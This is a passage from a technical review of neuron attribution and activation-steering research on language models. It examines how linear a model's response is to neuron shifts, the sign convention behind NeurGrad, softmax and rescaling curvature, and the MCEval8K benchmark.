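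Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the estimates can be used to find neurons that are useful for control. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the 1, 4 or 16 neurons that each method ranked highest and shifted them by up to 1, in steps of 0.1, in the direction that should raise the probability of the right answer. On Llama2-7B, shifting the neurons chosen by NeurGrad raised that probability the most. The researchers attribute this result to the precision of the estimates and to including negative neurons, which the other attribution methods leave out.

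The test favours NeurGrad, though, because it shifts every chosen neuron by the same amount, and ranking neurons by slope works best for that. Integrated gradients picks neurons that have a large activation as well as a decent slope, but the size of the activation doesn't add to the effect of a fixed shift.

### The sign puzzle

The raw gradient should have won the first comparison. The derivative of a probability with respect to an activation is, by definition, the ratio of output shift to activation shift as the shift becomes very small. If the response is nearly straight over ±2, the measured slope should equal the derivative in size and sign. Zhao and colleagues' own explanation of linearity makes the same assumption. It uses the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve near a point with its tangent:

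P(a + δ) ≈ P(a) + P′(a) × δ

In this formula, the slope of output shift against activation shift is the gradient P′(a), regardless of the sign of a. Yet the correlation between the raw gradient and the measured slope was about −0.9 in BERT and between −0.20 and 0.30 in Llama2.

These numbers make sense if a "shift" in the experiments pushed the activation away from zero instead of adding to it. Suppose the modified activation was

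a′ = a + s × sign(a)

where s is the shift. A neuron at 0.5 with a shift of 1 goes to 1.5, and a neuron at −0.5 with the same shift goes to −1.5. By the chain rule, the slope against s is

dP/ds = P′(a) × sign(a)

which is exactly the NeurGrad formula. On this reading the formula is no approximation found by trial and error. It is the ordinary gradient, restated for a different definition of a shift. The paper nowhere defines a shift this way, so this is an inference, but the published numbers support it in several ways.

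The correlations across models are consistent with the measured slope being the gradient times the activation's sign. If it is, and gradients average out to about zero, then the correlation between gradient and slope is 2q − 1, where q is the share of the total squared gradient that belongs to neurons with positive activations. A correlation of −0.89 gives a q of 5%, and −0.93 gives 3%. A small q is plausible in BERT, where GELU leaves most neurons at a small negative value. In Llama2, the correlations imply a q between 40% and 65%, roughly as expected for gated neurons whose activations can take either sign.

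The size of the errors is also consistent with wrong signs, at least in BERT. An estimate with the right size and the wrong sign is off by twice the slope, so if nearly every sign is wrong, the average error of the raw gradient should be about twice the average slope. That is 0.0070 in BERT-base and 0.0044 in the two larger BERT models. The measured errors were 0.0061, 0.0046 and 0.0045. In Llama2, where about half the signs should be wrong, the same reasoning underestimates the error by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

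Another clue comes from neurons at exactly zero. BERT-large has an average of 1,037 of them, according to the 2024 report. Zhao and colleagues set the slope of these neurons to zero because there are few of them. But a neuron at zero still has a gradient, and adding to its activation changes the output like any other addition, while a shift "away from zero" is undefined there.

The measured slopes in BERT-base match the full gradient to within 1% of the average slope, which doesn't fit an intervention that multiplies the activation. Replacing a with (1 + s) × a would also push it away from zero, but the slope would then be the gradient times a. For a BERT neuron at −0.1, that would be a tenth of the gradient in size.

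The 2024 report also gives the formula differently, as sign(a) × −gradient. With that minus sign, the estimate would have the wrong sign for every neuron, and its correlation with the measured slopes in BERT would be close to −1 instead of the reported +1. The minus sign must be a mistake unless most BERT activations were positive. The later version of the paper omits it.

Xin described the same problem on the discussion forum of PyTorch, a neural network library, in *About the sign of gradients from token probability w.r.t. intermediate activations*. Xin computed the gradient of a token's probability with respect to activations in a Llama-style feed-forward block, then checked it by raising and lowering the activations by hand. The observed effect seemed to depend on the sign of the activation. K. Frank replied that the sign has no special role when the change is an addition, and that a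 numerical check should agree with the computed gradient up to rounding error. Frank recommended using double precision and trying smaller and smaller shifts, because curvature affects the result of large shifts and rounding error hides the effect of very small ones.

The same check would resolve the puzzle. For a BERT neuron with an activation of −0.1 and a gradient of 0.01, adding 0.1 brings the activation to zero. If the probability rises by about 0.001, the gradient was right and the sweeps used a different kind of shift.

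### What makes a neuron positive

Whether a shift is an addition or a push away from zero changes what it means to call a neuron positive. The two definitions agree for neurons with positive activations and disagree for the rest:

| Activation | Gradient | Effect of adding to the activation | Effect of pushing it away from zero | Polarity according to NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.01 | Target rises | Target rises | Positive |
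| +0.5 | −0.01 | Target falls | Target falls | Negative |
| −0.5 | +0.01 | Target rises | Target falls | Negative |
| −0.5 | −0.01 | Target falls | Target rises | Positive |

NeurGrad calls a neuron positive if increasing the magnitude of its activation, while keeping the sign, makes the answer more likely, and negative if this makes the answer less likely. When the response is close to linear, setting a positive neuron to zero would therefore make the answer less likely, and setting a negative neuron to zero would make it more likely. The even split between the two then means that, on a given prompt, about half of a model's neurons raise the probability of the right answer and half lower it, mostly by tiny amounts.

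Defining the slope as the gradient times sign(a) helps in gated models, where the sign of an activation is partly a matter of convention. Switching to the equivalent description with the opposite sign reverses both the gradient and sign(a), so their product stays the same. Like any slope, the product still depends on the scale of the activation.

If a neuron has a negative activation and a NeurGrad value of +0.01, adding one to the activation lowers the answer's probability rather than raising it by a percentage point. Roughly half of the neurons in Llama2 and nearly all of those in BERT have negative activations. The raw gradient is therefore the right guide for adding to activations. NeurGrad gives the right direction for scaling them, since multiplying by any factor above one pushes an activation away from zero.

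### Slope and contribution

As the invented recipe neuron showed, how much a neuron matters on a prompt depends on its activation as well as its slope. It also depends on what that activation is compared with. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, write the effect of an intervention δ as approximately

effect ≈ gradient × δ

When δ is the difference between the neuron's activation on the prompt and its activation in some comparison case, the gradient times δ estimates the neuron's contribution relative to that case. Interpretability researchers call this estimate attribution patching because it approximates the effect of patching in the comparison value. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the method is a rediscovery of an older one, input times gradient, and equals integrated gradients with a single step. The three agree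 when the response is linear, because the gradient is then constant.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies attribution patching to feed-forward neurons, comparing an input with an alternative that differs in one respect, such as grammatical number. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference. Suppose a neuron has a gradient of 0.02, and its activation is 3.0 on a sentence about "the keys" and 2.9 on the same sentence about "the key". It contributes 0.06 to the probability of the right verb relative to an activation of zero, but only 0.002 relative to the singular sentence. Like the neurons that Yavuz tested on questions about capitals, it may be necessary for the prediction but carry almost no information about what differs between the inputs.

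Zhao and colleagues compare the methods in the table of estimators as estimates of one quantity, but some estimate the slope and others the contribution, which explains some of the results. For a roughly straight response, the integrated-gradients score is a × gradient, which equals |a| × NeurGrad. It has the same sign as NeurGrad for every neuron, so it correlates positively with the measured slopes in BERT, where the raw gradient fails. Its correlation is lower than NeurGrad's because |a| varies between neurons.

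The reliability of either estimate depends on the size of the change. Moving a single feed-forward neuron by two units usually causes a small disturbance, and the gradient predicts its effect well in most of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The gradient can fail for larger changes. *RelP* (2025) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of replacing the output of whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, when the model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. The estimates from plain attribution patching had almost no correlation (0.006) with the measured effects.

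RelP improves the estimate by changing the backward pass. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the given prompt, and takes the gradient of the result. Gated neurons multiply two factors, and the ordinary gradient credits the whole effect to each factor, counting it twice. RelP's "half rule" credits half to each. With these changes the correlation rose to 0.956, still using two forward runs and one backward pass. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual feed-forward neurons and found that it identified the neurons behind a behaviour better than integrated gradients did in almost every setting.

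*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) keeps the ordinary gradient and adds a second-order term for how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The basic version takes two backward passes per component and prompt instead of one. The paper's theory predicts the largest errors where this curvature is large relative to the effect. On the same kind of two-name task, it predicts that the uncorrected estimate will be accurate in GPT-2 and poor in Pythia-410M, an open research model with 410 million parameters.

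The choice of method can make little difference when ranking feed-forward neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared RelP with eight-step integrated gradients in Pythia-1B, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons that passed the later causal tests were in the top 35 of both rankings.

Ernst and colleagues had less success with neurons inside the attention heads. They used a corrected gradient like RelP's to select the 16 neurons in Llama 3.2 (3B) with the largest estimated effect on English–French translation, then intervened on a sample of them one at a time. Some of these neurons lowered the score of the right word instead of raising it. The response to stronger interventions was curved, and the best strength varied from neuron to neuron. When they changed two neurons in different layers together, the best strength differed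 between the two. Their method therefore uses the gradient only to choose a starting set, and recomputes the effects as it adjusts the strengths. A gradient describes the response near the starting point, so a ranking by gradient can also miss a neuron whose effect appears only under a strong intervention.

### Neurons that help and neurons that harm

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuronLLM, which scores feed-forward neurons using integrated gradients over 16 steps. It uses both ends of the ranking, labeling neurons that support a task "good" and those that hinder it "bad". Earlier methods for finding important neurons kept only those with high positive scores.

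Li and colleagues also changed the quantity whose gradient they take. Most earlier methods use the probability of the right answer over the whole vocabulary, which gives a high score to a neuron that makes every answer option likelier, even though it doesn't help the model choose. Suppose a neuron raises option A, the right answer, from 30% to 36% and option B from 20% to 24%. A gains six points, but its share of the two stays at 60%. Li and colleagues compute the probability of the right option among the four options only, so a neuron that raises all four in the same proportion scores zero.

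They turned each question into three by shuffling the answer options, and summed each neuron's scores over the three to guard against lucky guesses. Five questions per task were enough for the search. For each question they marked the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons as good and the 5,000 lowest as bad, then discarded any neuron that fell into both groups across the questions. From the rest they took the 100 best and the 100 worst. They doubled the activations of good neurons and set bad ones to zero to improve performance, and did the reverse to degrade it. Each intervention changed 100 neurons in total, or 0.03% of all neurons in Llama2-7B.

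They tested the method on naming entities, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. The table gives the average change in Llama2-7B's accuracy over the four tasks, as a percentage of the original accuracy:

| Neurons changed | Loss when degrading | Gain when improving |
|---|---|---|
| Good only | 42.1% | 14.3% |
| Bad only | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| Both | 51.4% | 16.7% |

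The best competing method, which uses only supportive neurons, reached a loss of 34.6% and a gain of 8.9%. Picking the neurons with the highest activations did no better than picking them at random. A large activation has little effect on the answer if the slope is close to zero.

The bad neurons mattered about as much as the good ones, which agrees with the even split that Zhao and colleagues found. For a neuron with a linear response, the two classifications are equivalent, because a positive integrated-gradients score means that the neuron's activation, whatever its sign, makes the answer more likely than an activation of zero would. Doubling its activation and setting it to zero should then have equal and opposite effects on the probability.

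The advantage of combining the two groups is harder to judge. Li and colleagues tried mixtures from one extreme to the other in steps of 10% and reported the best. If the extremes include using only good or only bad neurons, the best mixture can't do worse than either group alone, even if the groups don't interact. So the last row of the table is weak evidence for their claim that the two kinds of neuron work together like opposing pathways in the brain.

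Losses were also about three times as large as gains. This may be partly because accuracy can rise only on questions the model was getting wrong. The effects of changing 100 neurons at once may also not add up as their separate slopes would predict.

Some neurons appeared in the results for all four tasks, and changing them had a similar effect on each. Others helped with one task and hurt another. A neuron is therefore "good" or "bad" relative to a task, just as its polarity is relative to a prompt and a token.

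## Why the response is nearly linear, and where it stops

A transformer's token probabilities are a smooth function of its activations because GELU, Swish, the softmax and the rescaling steps are all smooth. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. Zhao and colleagues explain the linearity this way in their "local linear approximation hypothesis", which applies the first-order Taylor formula to the function that turns a layer's activations into token probabilities.

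They offer three observations in support. The correlation between activation shift and output shift weakens as the range widens and as more neurons change at once, and it is stronger in larger models, where each neuron has less influence. All three fit the hypothesis, but nearly any smooth function would behave the same way. Taylor's theorem guarantees a linear response close to the starting point but doesn't give the width of the linear range. The sweeps show that this range is at least ±2 units for most neurons in all seven models.

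The next term of the Taylor series shows what limits this range:

P(a + δ) ≈ P(a) + P′(a) × δ + ½ P″(a) × δ²

Here P″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose a neuron has a slope of 0.01 and a P″ of 0.001. For a shift of 2, the linear term is 0.02 and the quadratic term is 0.002, so a straight line leaves out 9% of the change. For a shift of 10, the terms are 0.1 and 0.05, and the line leaves out a third of it.

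The linear range is short if P″ is large or if the slope is close to zero. If a neuron has zero slope and a little curvature, its response is a parabola, and the correlation over a symmetric range is zero. By chance, some randomly drawn neurons will have almost no slope for a given token. Some of the minority that fail the linearity test may therefore have very weak effects and ordinary curvature.

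### How the softmax bends the response

Even if a neuron changed every logit in exact proportion to its activation, the probabilities would not follow a straight line. Let s_t be the change in token t's logit per unit of activation. In the softmax formula for the token's probability p_t, the numerator grows at the proportional rate s_t, and the denominator grows at the average of all the logit slopes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The ratio therefore grows at the difference between the two rates, and multiplying by p_t gives the slope:

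slope for token t = p_t × (s_t − Σ p_j × s_j)

A neuron that raises every logit equally has a slope of zero for every token. A neuron can also raise a token's logit but lower its probability, if it raises a main competitor's logit more. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1.3%, and one unit of activation adds 0.1 to the first logit, 0.3 to the second and nothing to the third. The probability-weighted average of these increases is about 0.152, so the first token's slope is 0.72 × (0.1 − 0.152), or about −0.037. Its probability falls at a rate of about 3.7 percentage points per unit of activation.

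The formula has an equivalent form that separates the neuron's effect from the model's confidence:

slope for token t = p_t × (1 − p_t) × (s_t − s̄)

where s̄ is the weighted average of the logit slopes of all the other tokens. If there are only two tokens, s̄ is simply the other token's logit slope. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when the token has a probability of 50% and 0.0099 when it has 99%. The same effect on the logits can therefore give slopes 25 times apart.

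Within one prompt, the factor p × (1 − p) is the same for every neuron and doesn't affect their ranking. It does affect comparisons between prompts, because a neuron will seem weak wherever the model already gives its answer a probability near 1. Dividing the slope by this factor corrects for this. A slope of 0.0024 is equivalent to 0.01 logits per unit for a token with 40% probability, and to 0.24 logits per unit for a token with 99% probability.

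The factor also changes as the probability moves, which bends the curve. The table shows how many percentage points a token's probability moves when the gap between its logit and a single competitor's changes, and how many the tangent line predicts.

| Change in logit gap | Starting at 50%: actual | Starting at 50%: tangent | Starting at 99%: actual | Starting at 99%: tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
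| −3 | −45.3 | −75.0 | −15.9 | −3.0 |
| −1 | −23.1 | −25.0 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| −0.1 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| +0.1 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| +1 | +23.1 | +25.0 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| +3 | +45.3 | +75.0 | +0.9 | +3.0 |

Starting from a probability of 50%, the response is nearly linear for about one logit in either direction. Starting from 99%, it is lopsided after one logit, because the probability can fall a long way but can barely rise.

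An ordinary neuron in a large model never moves the logits far enough for the softmax's curvature to matter. The average slope in Llama2-7B is about one millionth in probability per unit of activation, which for a token at 40% is about four millionths of a logit. Shifting the neuron by 10 units moves the logit gap by about 0.00004, and over that distance the softmax is effectively linear. Any bend in the response comes from earlier in the network or from rounding error.

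The most influential neurons must stop responding linearly well before the ends of a sweep from −10 to 10. Zhao and colleagues found more than 1,000 neurons in BERT-base with slopes above 0.1. For a token at 40%, a slope of 0.1 means 0.42 logits per unit. If the effect on the logits stayed proportional, the sweep would take the probability from 1% to 98%, while a linear response in probability would run from −60% to 140%, which is impossible.

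### The size of a shift relative to the residual stream

Rescaling also makes the response nonlinear. In Llama-type models, every block first rescales its input to a standard size, so doubling the whole residual stream would leave the block's output unchanged. Shifting a neuron adds a multiple of its write vector, which lengthens the residual stream and turns it towards the write vector. Rescaling removes the extra length, so later layers receive mainly the change in direction.

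Liu measures the size of an intervention accordingly, as the length of the added vector relative to the length of the residual stream:

g = (activation shift × length of write vector) / length of residual stream

If the write vector is at right angles to the residual stream, the two vectors form the short sides of a right triangle, and the new residual stream is the long side. The cosine of the angle between the new residual stream and the write vector, which Liu calls the alignment, is then

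alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

The share of the original direction that remains is 1 / √(1 + g²). For four doses, this gives:

| Relative dose g | Alignment with the write vector | Share of the original direction | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 6° |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 56° |

If the alignment grew in proportion to the dose g, it would equal g. It is 0.5% below that at a dose of 0.1, 11% below at 0.5 and 45% below at 1.5. The curve is nearly straight at small doses because its series, which begins g − ½g³, has no quadratic term.

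The shrinking share of the original direction adds a quadratic term. For a neuron in the last layer, the shift scales down all the existing logits by this factor, apart from what the neuron itself adds. A gap of 5 logits between two tokens shrinks to 4.5 at a dose of 0.5. A large shift therefore makes the prediction less confident, whether the activation goes up or down. If a neuron's write vector has little to do with the target token, the neuron can affect that token's probability mainly through this scaling, and the response will then be curved.

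Liu compared the alignment formula with measurements in six models, and it matched to two decimal places at every dose. The right-angle assumption is a safe one for most neurons, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. It fails for a neuron whose ordinary activation already contributes a good part of the residual stream. One such neuron in Llama-3.1-8B starts at an alignment of 0.36. The general formula, for a starting alignment c, is

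alignment = (c + g) / √(1 + 2cg + g²)

For this neuron, an upward dose of 0.5 raises the alignment by 0.32, to 0.68, while the same dose downward lowers it by 0.51, to −0.15. Equal doses up and down rotate the residual stream by different amounts, so the response curve would be asymmetric even if the later layers responded in exact proportion to the alignment.

The relative dose also depends on depth. Liu found that the shift needed to reach g = 1 grows towards the later layers, so a fixed shift of two units is a smaller intervention there than in an early layer. This may partly explain why the average slope size in Llama2 peaks in the middle layers and then declines, as Zhao and colleagues found, although it rises again in the last few. In BERT, the slopes grow with depth. BERT rescales the residual stream itself after each block, so its length can't build up from layer to layer.

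### Where the text breaks down

Liu also tested how large a dose makes a model's text collapse. For each model, Liu drew 24 random neurons and generated text while adding increasing multiples of their write vectors to the residual stream. Liu measured collapse by the share of two-word sequences in the text that were distinct, which drops when a model starts repeating itself. Liu had predicted that collapse would come at g = 1, where the added vector is as long as the residual stream vector.

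The linear response broke down somewhat later in five Qwen and Llama models, at average doses between 1.37 and 1.65. The average was 1.79 for Mistral-7B, 1.38 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.31 for Gemma-3-4B. When rescaled by each model's average, the curves all drop steeply at the same point, but individual neurons still vary. Within a model, the predicted doses accounted for 25% to 97% of the variation in the measured doses.

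Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its residual stream having nearly all its length in very few dimensions. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions carry most of a vector's length, had a median of 1.1 for Gemma-3, compared with 25 for Llama-3.1-8B and 184 for Mistral. If nearly all the length is in one dimension, the rest of the vector, which presumably holds most of the useful information, is short, so an added vector that is small compared with the whole can overwhelm the useful part.

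Concentration alone doesn't predict fragility. Phi-3.5-mini has a ratio of only 5.4 and is as robust as the Llama and Qwen models. Across eight models, the correlation between the ratio and the collapse dose was 0.67, which is not statistically significant. The explanation for Gemma is plausible, but it rests on a single model.

Liu found that the extra rescaling step after Gemma's feed-forward block caps the alignment at 0.19, so a single Gemma neuron can't cause this collapse through its own activation. Collapse occurs at an alignment of 0.30 (a dose of 0.31), which Liu reached only by adding the write vector directly to the residual stream. A sweep over a Gemma neuron's activation should therefore level off early, mainly because of the rescaling step rather than how later layers respond.

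The linear range ends long before the text breaks down. By a dose of 1, the alignment is 29% below the straight line, yet most of the models could still write coherently. A slope measured with small shifts can badly mispredict the effect of a larger shift, even one that leaves the text looking normal.

### Shifting many neurons at once

If single-neuron slopes fully described the network, the effect of shifting several neurons together would be the sum of their separate effects. Zhao and colleagues tested this in BERT-base and Llama2-7B. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew random sets of 1 to 4,096 neurons and shifted each neuron in the direction that should make the answer more likely, by up to 0.5 in steps of 0.01. The predicted change was the shift multiplied by the sum of the slopes estimated by NeurGrad.

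The correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as the sets of neurons grew, but it was still at least 0.7 for 4,096 neurons in both models. Larger shifts also lowered it. With shifts of up to 2, the correlation for 4,096 neurons in Llama2-7B was somewhat above 0.5, while in BERT-base it stayed above 0.8 in all the settings tested. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the effects accumulate across neurons and that one can partly predict the combined effect.

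A correlation of 0.7 means that the prediction accounts for about half of the variation in the outcome, and one of 0.5 means about a quarter. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size, and in BERT-base they are far too large. The average slope there is 0.0035, so adding up the slopes predicts that shifting 4,096 average neurons by 0.5 will raise the answer's probability by about 700 percentage points, when the real change cannot exceed 100. The high correlation in BERT-base therefore shows only that larger predictions tend to go with larger changes.

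In Llama2-7B, the same calculation predicts a rise of 0.2 percentage points for a shift of 0.5, and 0.8 points for a shift of 2. The softmax is nearly linear over shifts this small, so it can't explain why the correlation falls. The cause must be interactions in the layers in between, or rounding error.

Interactions are likely in large sets of neurons for two reasons. First, the first-order formula has one term for each neuron, but the second-order formula also has a term for every pair, and 4,096 neurons form about 8.4 million pairs. Second, the combined dose is much larger than any single one. If the write vectors had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, the sum of 4,096 of them would be about 64 times as long as one. Shifts with a relative dose of 0.01 each, harmless alone, would then add up to a dose of about 0.64, where the alignment curve has clearly begun to bend.

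Ernst and colleagues found curved responses with far fewer neurons in their translation experiment on attention heads. They expressed each shift as a multiple of the average difference in the neuron's activation between prompts with ten worked examples of a task and prompts with none. They measured the logit of the correct French word, averaged over 100 prompts without examples, so the final softmax did not contribute to the curvature.

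Their paper illustrates how an interaction arises with a tiny network that copies a number x and multiplies the two copies, so that the output is x². With x = 3, the output is 9:

| Change | Output | Actual gain | Gain predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 before copying | 4 × 4 = 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Add 1 to one copy | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 5 × 4 = 20 | 11 | 9 |

The two separate gains add up to 10, but the combined gain is 11. The extra 1 is the product of the two shifts, and no measurement on a single neuron could reveal it. Making the second change first and then recalculating the gradient for the other improves the predicted total from 9 to 10. Transformers contain many such products, since gated neurons multiply two factors and attention multiplies its weights by the information it moves.

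Ernst and colleagues' method relies on this kind of recalculation, and their results show roughly how much accuracy is lost when curvature and interactions are ignored. They compared the method with a simpler version that picks neurons once by their estimated effect and scales all the shifts by one common factor. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. The larger set contains as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, between 2,560 and 4,096.

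| Model | 64 neurons, chosen once | 64 neurons, refined | Larger set, chosen once | Larger set, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 66% | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 53% | 87% | 80% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 72% | 86% | 88% | 89% |

Refinement helps most when the set of neurons is small. With thousands of neurons, each may need only a modest shift, and a first-order estimate is good enough for that, though the comparison doesn't test this directly.

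These results are consistent with the high linearity ratios that Zhao and colleagues found. They picked neurons at random, and most had tiny effects. Ernst and colleagues selected neurons with large estimated effects and shifted them far enough to make a model carry out a task it otherwise failed. Selecting neurons this way favours those most likely to push the network out of its linear range.

### Steering along whole directions

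Many researchers steer models by adding a vector to the residual stream instead of changing neurons. This is geometrically the same as shifting a neuron, except that the researcher chooses the direction. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports the most extensive evidence that the response can be linear with this method too. For each of five moral values, the steering direction is the average residual stream on short scenarios about that value minus the average on other scenarios.

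The experiment covered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used seven doses per model and value, setting each dose as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream at the layer, which is in effect Liu's g. They gave the model a moral questionnaire and calculated its expected rating from the probabilities of the possible answers. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and value, a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the ratings, and the rating moved in the intended direction.

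The geometry makes this result less surprising. The models' general knowledge held up at doses of up to 20% of the residual stream's length, and at that dose the alignment is only 2% below the straight line. The researchers also chose the layer for each combination by how well its responses followed the dose, which favours layers with straight responses. The 68 out of 70 therefore shows that a layer with a nearly linear response usually exists, but it is weaker evidence about how an arbitrary layer responds.

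In a different experiment, Bianco and Shiller (2026, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*) found a response that was flat near zero. Gemma-2-9B played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 to win that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause the model pain, others that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. The steering direction was the average activation on the pleasure prompts minus the average on the pain prompts. Bianco and Shiller added this direction at the last token, after layer 15, and measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3".

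Without steering, this gap was 1.25 logits. Steering at strength +200 raised it to 2.19, and −200 lowered it to −0.31. Strengths between −2 and 2 didn't change it. As a check, Bianco and Shiller steered along the direction that separates the stored vectors of the tokens "2" and "3", which should change the gap directly. This moved the gap by 0.41 logits per unit near zero and by about 50 logits at +200.

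The flat stretch may be a rounding effect. All the gaps reported in the paper are multiples of 1/32 of a logit, or about 0.031. The gap along the pleasure–pain direction changes by 2.5 logits over the full range of 400 units, an average of about 0.006 per unit. At that rate, a strength of 2 would change the gap by 0.0125 logits, which would round to zero. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a response that starts only at high strengths from a shallow straight line. The paper's layer-by-layer table does list small non-zero slopes "near 0", but these equal the change at +200 divided by 200, so they are averages over the range from 0 to +200.

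In the check itself, the response flattened along the direction between the two stored vectors. The average effect out to +200 was 0.25 logits per unit, well below the initial 0.41. The alignment curve predicts this flattening, but Gemma-2 also squeezes each logit into the range from −30 to 30, so the gap can't exceed 60, and at −200 it had reached −58. Separating the two causes requires the length of the residual stream, which Bianco and Shiller didn't report. For the same reason, their strengths of up to 200 can't be compared with the doses in the moral values experiment.

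Neighbouring layers can also respond in opposite ways to the corresponding pleasure–pain direction, even at doses of the same size. Adding a positive multiple after layer 12 or 14 raised the preference for "2", but adding one after layer 13 lowered it by 0.69 logits, and a negative multiple there raised it by 0.56.

### Is a layer the same linear function on every prompt?

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, studied linearity one layer at a time, treating each layer as a function that turns the residual stream at the last token into a new one. The Jacobian describes the layer's local behaviour as a table of slopes, one for each pair of input and output entries. For Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, that is about 5.3 million slopes per layer.

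Local linearity in the Taylor sense means that a layer's Jacobian predicts the effect of small changes around a particular activation. Skifstad and colleagues needed the stronger condition that the Jacobian stays roughly the same across prompts, so that they could calculate it once, at an average activation, and use it for every prompt.

To test this, they calculated 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using different inputs, and scored how similar each pair was on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were around 0.8 in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. When all the inputs concerned the same concept, such as clouds, the middle layers scored around 0.5.

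The score compares only the directions in which the layers' outputs change most, so two Jacobians can score as similar even when different changes to the input produce those output changes. Part of the similarity is automatic, because every layer copies the incoming residual stream and adds its result to it, and the copying has the same Jacobian on every prompt. The scores therefore don't imply that a given neuron has a similar effect on all prompts. A neuron's slope for a token depends on the Jacobians of all later layers and on the softmax, and it can change sign between prompts.

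Skifstad and colleagues used the averaged Jacobians to plan how much to steer at each layer. Their method, the linear quadratic regulator from engineering, uses a linear model of a system to choose the smallest interventions that bring a quantity close to a target. In their toxicity test, Gemma-2-2B's share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. This is only indirect evidence of linearity, because the method measures the actual activation at every layer and corrects for deviations from the target. Such feedback can work well even when the linear model is rather poor.

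Their theory gives a limit on the error of the linear prediction for one layer:

error ≤ ½ × L × (distance from the reference activation)²

where L is a constant that reflects how sharply the layer's response bends. Doubling the distance can quadruple the error, the same pattern as in the quadratic term of the Taylor formula. They estimated L from the largest errors they saw in sampled runs, and the resulting limit on the accumulated error held at every layer in ten test runs. The bound concerns the activations inside the model, so it leaves open how large an error in the final probabilities would be.

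### Probability, logit or text

These studies differ in what they measured as well as in what they changed:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Random feed-forward neurons | Probability of the right answer |
| Ernst and colleagues | Attention neurons with large estimated effects | Logit of the right answer |
| *Tracing Moral Foundations* | A direction linked to a moral value | Average questionnaire rating |
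| Bianco and Shiller | A direction linked to pleasure and pain | Gap between two logits |
| Skifstad and colleagues | The residual stream at one layer | The residual stream at later layers |
| Liu | A neuron's write vector, at large doses | Generated text |

The choice of measurement can change the shape of the response even when the underlying effect is the same. Imagine a neuron that adds exactly 0.5 to the logit gap between a new token and the current favourite for each unit of activation. The gap starts at −2, and the model always outputs the likelier of the two:

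| Activation shift | Logit gap | Probability of the new token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | Current favourite |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | Current favourite |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 6 | +1 | 73% | New token |
| 8 | +2 | 88% | New token |

As the shift grows, the logit gap changes linearly, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, and the output changes in a single step. Someone looking only at the text would see no effect for small shifts and a sudden change at 4 units, and might infer a threshold inside the network. A questionnaire rating behaves much like a probability, because it is an average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities. Its response looks linear as long as steering changes those probabilities only moderately.

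Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early change in wording can grow over a sentence. A slope for the next token can't capture that. In Liu's main example, a neuron makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add, and the switch takes about eight tokens to show up in the text. This neuron ranked last among 61 by its gradient for the next token.

The neuron ranked first by curvature, the second-order term for the same token. That helps explain why the gradient missed it, but curvature was no better at finding such neurons. When Liu scanned 200 neurons for high curvature, those that stood out in the Qwen models had no effect on the arithmetic when steered one at a time. Liu also tried to use the first two terms of the Taylor series to calculate the dose at which a behaviour would switch. The formula did not work consistently across behaviours, so Liu measures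 the switching dose directly.

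## Whether the slopes carry information about language skills

The linearity results show that a neuron can change the probability of an answer, but not that it has anything to do with the skill of finding that answer. Zhao and colleagues went further and argued that the slopes represent a model's knowledge. They tested this by trying to predict the right answers to questions from the slopes alone. If a simple classifier can do that, the slopes must contain information about the answers. It is harder to establish whether this information concerns a language skill or only the model's own output.

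### Questions with one-token answers

A slope belongs to one target token, so the test needed questions whose answers are single tokens. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of them, MCEval8K, from existing datasets. It has 22 multiple-choice tasks in six genres:

| Genre | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | Parts of speech, phrase types, named entities, grammatical errors |
| Content classification | Film reviews, news topics, Amazon star ratings |
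| Natural language inference | Entailment, paraphrase, most plausible continuation |
| Factuality | Fact-checking, facts, commonsense, dated facts |
| Self-reflection | Hallucinations in dialogue, toxic comments, stereotypes |
| Multilinguality | Identifying a language; parts of speech, star ratings, facts and entailment in five languages |

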